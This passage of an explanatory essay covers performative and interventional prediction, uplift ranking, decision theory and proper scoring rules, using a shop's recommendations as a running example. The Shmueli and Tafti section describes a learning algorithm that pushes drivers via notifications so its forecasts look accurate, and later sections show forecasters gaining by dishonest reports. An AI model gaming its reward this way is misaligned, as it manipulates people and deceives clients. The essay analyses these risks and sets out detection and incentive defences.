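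Zezulka and Genin also discuss a proposal, which they attribute to Miller and colleagues, among others, to choose forecasts by their results. They object that caseworkers who suspect this will stop taking the forecasts at face value, and the forecasts will then no longer have the intended effect.

A third approach skips the forecast and trains a system to output the best allocation for a given goal. This works for people who share the goal. But two caseworkers who disagree about whether a man should receive training can't settle it with a list of the hundred neediest people or the hundred who would benefit most. He could be on the first list and gain nothing from training, or rank 101st for benefit and still gain a lot.

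### Forecasting the outcome of each option

Zezulka and Genin's alternative is to forecast what would happen under each option and leave the choice to the people responsible for it. In their notation, Y¹ is a person's outcome with the intervention, Y⁰ is the outcome without it, and D is 1 if the person receives it and 0 if not. The outcome in the records is

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D)

An ordinary forecast of Y depends on a guess about the decision D, so it predicts what will happen if the doctor proceeds as usual. For asthmatics, the records mostly contain Y¹, the outcome with intensive care, and it is a mistake to read it as Y⁰, the outcome without it. A hospital with forecasts of both would see that asthmatics face a high risk at home and a low one in intensive care. The shop already has both forecasts for restless subscribers, 0.70 and 0.30, and two managers with different aims can both use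 them.

This is a philosophical argument with two worked cases, and the harm to asthmatics is hypothetical. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that forecasting the outcome under each option is harder, especially for options nobody has tried. They accept that an ordinary forecast is enough if the decision can't affect the outcome, as when someone checks the weather before taking an umbrella. They leave open how often ordinary forecasts cause harm in practice.

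Their proposal also requires that reporting the forecasts doesn't change Y⁰ or Y¹ themselves. They note that doctors who hear that a patient will do well in hospital might become complacent and provide worse care, and that a patient who overhears a forecast might become too alarmed to respond to treatment. To rule these out, they assume that the people who choose the treatment aren't the ones who provide it, and that forecasts stay private or are shared sensitively with the patient.

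A displayed match score breaks this assumption, since the customer is supposed to read it. The shop can restore the assumption by treating the displayed number as the recommendation and keeping its forecasts private. For the customers in the retraining example, the shop would forecast a purchase probability of 0.20 if the assistant displays 0, 0.40 if it displays 0.4, and 0.70 if it displays 1. These are private predictions in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, and all three can be correct. Estimating them requires records in which similar customers saw different scores.

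The separation doesn't determine which number the shop should display. Only a score of 0.4 would also be true if customers read it as a forecast of what people like them do. Honesty is therefore a reason to prefer 0.4, and it matters more than squared error, which would be lower if the shop displayed zero.

### From a pilot group to everyone

A shop usually tries out a displayed score on some of its customers first. In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a model may do on new people than on those in its training sample. The usual bounds assume that the model doesn't change either group. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, derive bounds for cases where the sample, the wider population or both react to the forecasts.

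Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers react in ways that make the predictions look right, and everyone else reacts in ways that make them wrong. The bounds on the model's performance cover this case, and they loosen as the share of people who change their behaviour grows. A company that influences more people can therefore guarantee less about how its model will perform. In German employment records from 1975 to 2017, the bound loosens as the employment service assigns more jobseekers to training. Rodemann and colleagues also find that retraining on a sample that has already reacted can improve the guarantee.

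An employment service knows whom it has sent on a course, and a navigation app may see a driver leave the planned route. A shop can't tell which customers bought because of a score, so it would need a randomised test to estimate what share did.

These bounds compare a model with the best alternative on the data that the model itself produces, which is the standard for stability. By that standard, a displayed score of 0.4 has no excess error, regardless of its effect on sales, so the bounds do not measure whether the forecasts have good effects.

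### People who adapt to the model

In the cases so far, the forecast has changed the outcome but not the features. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss a bank whose interest rates depend on predicted defaults. They suggest that the bank could account for the effect of its rates by forecasting default separately at each rate, which is again a forecast for each option. A harder problem is that applicants who know about the model may change their payment habits to look more reliable.

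*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies this as a game in which a "leader" publishes a prediction rule and a "follower" then changes some features to get a better result. In the paper's example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. Adding safety features lowers both the predicted and the actual risk, whereas choosing another colour lowers only the predicted risk.

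Suppose half of drivers are cautious and claim at a rate of 5%, while the other half claim at 15%. Suppose also that 80% of the cautious drivers have white cars, but only 20% of the others do. Owners of white cars then claim at a rate of 7%, and everyone else at 13%. If the insurer sets premiums by colour and everybody switches to white, it will collect premiums for 7 claims per hundred drivers but pay out on 10.

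One defence is to predict only from the direct causes of the outcome. People can then improve their forecast only by changing something that also affects the outcome. This discards useful information, so Kühne and colleagues recommend a larger set of features called the stable blanket. It can include effects of the outcome, but not those that people can manipulate or anything those effects cause in turn. A doctor estimating whether someone has a disease could use a blood marker that the disease raises, if patients cannot alter it. For two common kinds of objective that the people being predicted may have, Kühne and colleagues prove that predictions from the stable blanket are at least as good for the person making them as predictions from direct causes alone.

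To retrain, the leader has to deploy a model and see how people react, but these guarantees hold before any reaction. They require the leader to know which features people can change and, for the main results, the causal graph. If the graph is unknown, the leader needs data from several environments.

The game also assumes that people affect the outcome only by changing their features. It doesn't cover a match score that persuades the customer directly, so choosing features carefully won't protect the shop from that effect.

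## Choosing recommendations and rewarding the forecaster

Suppose every recommendation in the shop's records came with a voucher. Each voucher costs the shop 0.15 of the profit on a sale, whether or not the customer buys the product. The owner has to decide whether to send the recommendation and voucher to everyone or to no one. Sending them increases profit only if it raises the probability of a purchase by more than 0.15.

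The observational forecasts are 0.52 with the recommendation and 0.18 without it. The gap of 0.34 exceeds the cost by 0.19, so an owner who relied on these forecasts would send the voucher to everyone and expect to gain the profit on 190 sales per thousand customers. The interventional forecasts are 0.40 and 0.30. Their gap of 0.10 is 0.05 less than the cost, so the shop would actually lose the profit on 50 sales per thousand customers.

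In general, the shop should choose the recommendation a with the highest value of

E[ U(a, Y) | do(A=a) ]

where U(a, y) is what the outcome y is worth to the shop after recommendation a. Here U is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, minus 0.15 if the customer got a voucher. Sending the voucher to everyone is worth 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 per customer and sending it to no one is worth 0.30. The old policy, which sent it to half of the customers, was worth 0.35 − 0.075 = 0.275, so the shop has been losing money on vouchers all along.

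The answer changes if the voucher is a discount on the product itself, because then it costs the shop money only when a customer buys. A sale with the voucher is worth 0.85, so sending it to everyone is worth 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34 per customer, compared with 0.30 for sending it to no one. Most of the gain comes from indifferent customers, whose average value rises from 0.10 to 0.17. The average value of keen customers rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, because half of them would have paid full price. The uplift is the same for both types, so the shop needs the forecast for each option and not just the difference between them.

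### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers disagree about which of the two kinds of probability a rational person should use. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Someone who naively applied the evidential rule to the shop's records would compare 0.52 − 0.15 = 0.37 with 0.18 and send out the vouchers. In the records, a recommendation indicated that the customer was probably keen, but sending vouchers to indifferent customers won't make them keen.

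Defenders of evidential decision theory reply with the tickle defence, which says that a careful reasoner conditions on everything it knows, including why it is making the choice. If the owner sends the voucher to everyone because of a forecast for the whole shop, receiving one is no evidence of a customer's type. Half of the recipients are keen, the expected purchase rate is 0.40, and the evidential rule rejects the voucher too. The same reasoning applies to the woman whose potassium deficiency leads her to eat bananas and gives her migraines. If the deficiency leads her to eat bananas by causing a craving she can feel, eating one is no further evidence of a migraine once she has noticed the craving.

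In statistical terms, conditioning on the reasons for a choice means adjusting for the confounder, so the tickle defence works only if the reasoner knows those reasons. An analyst with someone else's records may not know them, and an assistant that runs on a large neural network may respond to details of a customer's behaviour that it can't report. The choice then still carries information about the customer, and the evidential calculation can go wrong. The two theories also disagree in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the choice and already acted on the prediction, but the voucher decision doesn't have that structure.

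Researchers who study forecasts for decision-makers generally favour interventional prediction. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, model an agent who picks the option with the highest expected utility according to a forecast. They point out that this requires a forecast of the outcome under do(A), and they assume that nothing confounds the option and the outcome. A shop that works from old records has to justify that assumption by randomising recommendations or adjusting for confounders.

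### Ranking products by uplift

Most recommenders rank products by the probability of a purchase. In 2008, Bodapati argued that a firm should instead consider how much recommending a product changes that probability. His model of consumer behaviour explicitly includes the firm's recommendation and describes how customers' purchases differ from what they would have bought without it. Firms can estimate the model from data.

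Suppose the shop has room to recommend one product, and recommending it doesn't affect sales of the other:

| Product | Purchase probability if recommended | If not recommended | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charger | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Desk lamp | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Ranking by purchase probability puts the charger first. Per thousand customers, recommending the charger leads to 600 charger sales and 100 lamp sales, while recommending the lamp leads to 580 and 300. Recommending the lamp therefore brings in 180 more sales, even though a log of purchases after recommendations would show twice as many sales for the charger. If the products earn different amounts, the shop should multiply each product's uplift, 20 sales for the charger and 200 for the lamp, by its profit per sale. Recommending the charger would be more profitable only if it earned more than ten times as much per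 sale as the lamp.

Differences in awareness could explain these numbers. Suppose people buy a product if they know about it and like it, and a recommendation only makes them aware of it. If 60% of customers like the charger and about 97% already know about it, the recommendation can inform only the remaining 3%. If 30% like the lamp and a third know about it, two thirds of its potential buyers are still unaware. The uplift is the share who like the product multiplied by the share who don't yet know about it. Ranking by purchase probability takes account of how many people like a product, but it tends to favour products that nearly everyone already knows about.

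### Forecasting the effect of saying nothing

A shop assistant in a physical store also has to decide whether to approach a customer. In *See, Foresee, Act*, Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a few video frames of a customer who hasn't asked for help and chooses whether to greet the customer, ask a question, give information, recommend a product or hold back.

The system works in three steps. It first describes what is visible, such as the customer's gaze and posture, and infers what the customer wants. For each of the five actions, it then forecasts the customer's next state, along with a benefit, a risk and a reward. Finally, it compares the forecasts and picks an action. To find out whether the forecasts helped, the researchers removed some or all of them from the final step:

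| Forecasts available to the final step | Correct choices out of 509 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All five actions | 324 | 63.65% |
| Every action except holding back | 244 | 47.94% |
| None | 231 | 45.38% |

Without the forecast for holding back, the system lost most of the benefit of forecasting, although it could still hold back and was still told that this was a valid choice. Part of the drop may have occurred simply because a model can perform worse when an input it normally receives is missing. Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 68.96% and 69.74% on the same test, both higher than the full system.

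"Correct" here means the system agreed with a label. The examples are synthetic, and their labels come from rules about good sales practice that language models applied and sales experts reviewed. The same rules determined the consequences the system learned to forecast. Forecasts that reproduced the rules would therefore raise the score even if real customers reacted differently. The dataset also includes 418 scenes from real stores, but these were staged. The study supports including "none" among the options to forecast, but it has no evidence about what happens to customers when the system speaks or stays silent.

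### More sales and better-served customers

Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a rise in a customer's apparent intention to buy as a measure of the customer's welfare. Uplift in purchases counts a customer who was glad to discover a product the same as one who bought it only to end the conversation. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how much a persuasive chatbot can change what people choose, but that change doesn't imply that the sponsored books suited them better.

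Suppose the shop follows up after three months and finds that 90 of the 200 additional lamp buyers are pleased and 110 regret the purchase, while all 20 additional charger buyers are pleased. If a welcome purchase counts as +1 and a regretted one as −1, recommending the lamp is worth −20 and recommending the charger +20, so the charger now ranks above the lamp even though the purchase forecasts were correct.

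The remedy is to change the outcome Y, since interventional forecasting works with any outcome the shop can measure. Choosing the outcome means choosing what to value, even for a shop that uses purchases because they are easy to count. Y could be "bought the product and kept it", or a satisfaction rating that also covers customers who bought nothing. The rating is better for an assistant that sometimes advises people against a purchase, because that advice can only lower sales. Both outcomes take longer to measure than purchases, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't.

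### Making forecasts come true

A forecaster may also have reasons of its own for preferring one outcome. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, consider a platform that sells forecasts of its users' behaviour to business clients. The platform can make its forecasts look more accurate by pushing users towards the predicted behaviour. Their example is a ride-sharing platform that wants to sell risk scores to a car insurer, with the risk measured by how much a driver uses the app while driving:

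1. The platform trains an ordinary prediction model on past data.
2. It selects a sample of drivers to show the insurer and forecasts each driver's app use a week ahead.
3. During that week, it varies the number and type of notifications that each driver receives, so that the driver's app use moves towards the forecast. An algorithm that learns by trial and error could do this automatically, if its reward is a small forecast error.
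4. At the end of the week, the platform compares the forecasts with the drivers' behaviour and shows the insurer how accurate they were.

The example is fictitious. Shmueli and Tafti argue that platforms have the means and motive to do this, but present no evidence that any platform has. They add that it could happen without any intention to deceive if engineers give the algorithm a badly chosen goal.

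Uplift models also combine forecasts with interventions, but they forecast the effect of an intervention to decide who should get it. Under its scheme, the platform makes a forecast first and then intervenes to make it come true.

The scheme's effect on accuracy follows from a standard formula. For a driver with features x, the expected squared error of a forecast is normally

EPE(x) = σ² + Bias² + Var

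where σ² is the unpredictable variation in behaviour, Bias is the driver's true average minus the model's average forecast, and Var is the variation in the forecast from one training sample to another. Let do(B) stand for the platform's notifications during the week. The error then becomes

EPE′(x) = σ′² + (CATE + Bias)² + Var

The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is how much the notifications change average behaviour for drivers with features x. The term σ′² is the unpredictable variation that remains under do(B). The notifications don't change Var, which only more training data or a steadier model can reduce.

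Suppose a certain kind of driver uses the app for 20% of driving time on average and the model forecasts 30%, so the bias is −0.10. With σ² = 0.010 and Var = 0.001, the platform has these possibilities:

| Change in average app use | Remaining variation σ′² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| +10 points | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| +10 points | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| +25 points | 0.010 | 0.0335 |

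A push that exactly cancels the bias removes the second term. If it also makes drivers more alike, the error falls further. In this case, a push of more than 20 points, twice the bias, makes the forecast worse than leaving drivers alone. If a model has no bias, the platform gains only by reducing the variation among drivers.

The insurer sees an error of 0.006 before it buys the scores. After the sale, the platform has no reason to keep pushing drivers, and the error returns to 0.021. The drivers fare worse, because the platform has confirmed that they are dangerous by encouraging them to use their phones at the wheel, which is also the opposite of what the insurer wants.

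Shmueli and Tafti think a business client is unlikely to detect the scheme with a routine A/B test. If the insurer randomly divides its customers between two safety messages, for example, each group will contain about the same share of drivers whom the platform has pushed. The influence affects both averages equally, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

That argument applies to tests of the client's own actions. A test of the platform would have to compare drivers in the demonstration with drivers outside it. The insurer could ask for forecasts for a large number of drivers, randomly assign half of them to the demonstration, tell the platform which half, and measure app use independently in both. A smaller error in the demonstration half would reveal the scheme. The insurer could also keep the choice of drivers secret, which would force the platform to push everyone. Both methods require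 outcome data that don't come from the platform.

### Paying only for the option that the shop chooses

A forecaster who can't influence customers may still influence the shop. Businesses that pay for forecasts can use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. For example, a business can pay 1 − (p − y)² for a forecast p and an outcome y, which is 1 minus the Brier score. If the true purchase rate is q, the expected payment is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², which is highest at p = q.

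This reasoning assumes that the forecast doesn't affect q. Suppose there is no voucher and the forecaster reports a probability for each option. The shop chooses the option with the higher probability and can score only that option's forecast. The true rates are 0.40 with the recommendation and 0.30 without it.

An honest forecaster reports a purchase probability of 0.40 with the recommendation and 0.30 without it. The shop makes the recommendation, and the forecaster's expected payment is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. If the forecaster instead reports 0.20 and 0.30, the shop makes no recommendation and loses 100 sales per thousand customers, but the expected payment rises to 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. The payment is higher because purchases are easier to predict without the recommendation, and nobody can check the false 0.20 when the recommendation isn't made.

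Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), describes a version of it in a decision market, where experts take turns improving a forecast for each option and earn money for the improvement. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market's forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, while an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert only corrects the forecast for A, the manager still hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also lowers the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert earns money for the correction.

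### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by having the decision-maker choose partly at random, so that every option has some probability of being chosen. The decision-maker then divides the forecaster's payment by the probability of the chosen option. If option a has probability d and is chosen, the payment is s/d, where s is the payment from an ordinary proper scoring rule. Option a therefore contributes d × s/d = s to the expected payment, regardless of d. The forecaster can no longer gain by making one option more likely than another, and earns the most in expectation by being accurate about each.

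Suppose the shop follows the higher forecast for 90% of customers, chosen at random, and does the opposite for the other 10%:

| How the shop chooses and pays | Honest report (0.40 and 0.30) | False report (0.20 and 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the forecast, ordinary payment | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Follows it for 90%, ordinary payment | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Follows it for 90%, payment divided by probability | 1.55 | 1.51 |

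In the last row, the honest forecaster expects 0.76 for the recommendation and 0.79 for no recommendation. The dishonest one expects only 0.72 for the recommendation, because the forecast of 0.20 is off by 20 points and the shop now sometimes checks it. The middle row shows that randomising without changing the payment isn't enough in this example.

This is inverse propensity weighting applied to a payment instead of a record, and it also requires overlap. Chen and colleagues prove that no payment formula can make honesty the uniquely best policy if some option has no chance of being chosen. If two forecasters disagree only about that option, each expects the same payment whatever they report about it, so neither has a reason to prefer the truth.

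The method shares a weakness with inverse propensity weighting. In the example, the shop loses about 10 sales per thousand customers by doing the opposite of what the honest forecast suggests for 10% of them. If it did this for only 1% of customers, it would lose about one sale per thousand but would have to multiply some payments by 100. Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

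A shop with thousands of customers loses little by sometimes choosing recommendations at random, and the random choices also produce the records it needs for later forecasts. Randomising is harder to accept in a decision that happens only once, because the manager would have to risk hiring the developer with the worse forecast. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking experts to forecast a proxy for the outcome, so that the decision-maker can choose the best option without randomising. This helps only if the decision-maker can find a proxy that is closely related to the outcome and becomes known whichever option is chosen.

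### Paying for results as well as accuracy

The shop could instead give the forecaster a share of the result. If it pays the forecaster 1 for every purchase and 0 otherwise, the honest report earns an expected 0.40 and the false one 0.30. This rewards the forecaster for helping the shop choose well, but not for reporting accurate numbers. Reporting 0.90 and 0.30 would also earn an expected 0.40, because it leads to the same choice.

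Boeken and colleagues show that the shop can correct this by adding a small payment for accuracy. It must be too small to outweigh the difference between a better and a worse option. In the shop that difference is 0.10, so suppose the added payment is 0.05 × [1 − (p − y)²], where p is the forecast for the chosen option:

- The honest report of 0.40 and 0.30 earns 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.438.
- The exaggerated report of 0.90 and 0.30 earns 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.51 = 0.4255.
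- The false report of 0.20 and 0.30 earns 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.79 = 0.3395.

The shop doesn't need to randomise, but it has to know in advance that its options differ by more than 0.05. The forecast for the rejected option also remains unchecked. A forecaster who reported 0.40 and 0.05 would earn the same 0.438, and an owner who used those numbers to decide about the voucher would calculate an uplift of 0.35.

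If many customers receive the same forecast, the shop can also stop paying for predictability. Boeken and colleagues suggest basing the penalty on the squared difference between the forecast f and the observed purchase rate p̂, corrected for chance:

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

Here n is the number of customers who got the chosen option. The second term removes the amount by which p̂ would miss the true rate by chance, so a correct forecast has an expected penalty of zero whether purchases are easy or hard to predict. The dishonest forecaster who reported 0.20 and 0.30 would now earn the same as the honest one, because the forecast of 0.30 for the chosen option is correct. The honest forecaster would earn more only if there were some chance of the other forecast being checked.

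None of these schemes accounts for a forecaster with a separate stake in the decision, such as a manufacturer who supplies forecasts for its own products. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for such cases. In one example, an expert from one division of a company misreports demand for certain products to steer research money towards that division. A shop whose forecaster has such a stake could more easily buy its forecasts from someone without one.

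### When the report itself changes the outcome

The methods above also assume that the forecast affects the customer only through the option the shop chooses. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast can affect the outcome by another route, such as the customer reading it, the causal graph alone does not guarantee that a correct forecast exists for each option.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study a forecaster whose report p changes the probability of the outcome to f(p). They call a report honest if p = f(p), meaning that the prediction is still accurate after it is made public. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one report is honest and a different report scores higher. This can happen even when the report has only a weak influence on the outcome.

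The payment formula above shows why. Its expected value is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², where q = f(p). Shifting an honest report by a small amount h lowers the expected payment through the last term, but only by an amount proportional to h². The shift also changes q, which changes the unpredictability q(1 − q) by an amount proportional to h. For small h the second effect is larger, so a small shift in the right direction raises the expected payment, unless the honest report is exactly one half, where unpredictability peaks, or small changes in the report don't affect q. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f varies smoothly and at random, the report between 0 and 1 with the highest expected payment is almost never honest.

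They also limit how far the best-paid report can be from honest. With two possible outcomes and a payment based on squared error, a best-paid report of p misses the resulting probability by at most L × |p − ½|, where L is the sensitivity of the outcome to the report. A sensitivity of 0.1 therefore allows an error of up to 5 percentage points. In the match score example, the sensitivity is 0.5, so the limit is 25 points, and the best-paid score of zero misses by 20.

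With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the shop likes, but only by rewarding accuracy far more for some probabilities than for others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and they prove that every rule that makes the error arbitrarily small has this defect. With three or more outcomes, as when a shop displays a forecast of which of several products a customer will choose, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

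To see how large the errors might be, the researchers simulated 948 random linear relationships between reports and outcomes, each with five possible outcomes. The average straight-line distance between the highest-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. They describe this as a toy setting, and real influence could be weaker or stronger. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where the user can also audit forecasts.

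Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the forecaster aim for a performatively stable report, which retraining leaves unchanged, instead of the highest-scoring one. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a stable report is always honest. Prediction markets come close to the same result if every trader is small, because no single trader gains much by moving the outcome.

Several forecasts can be honest and still lead to very different outcomes. In one example, a newspaper's program publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate once published. Under the example's formula for how readers respond, retraining from a first forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and retraining from one above 0.6 leads to 0.9. A scoring rule based on squared error gives the same expected score to both final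 forecasts, but the bank's customers are much better off with 0.1.
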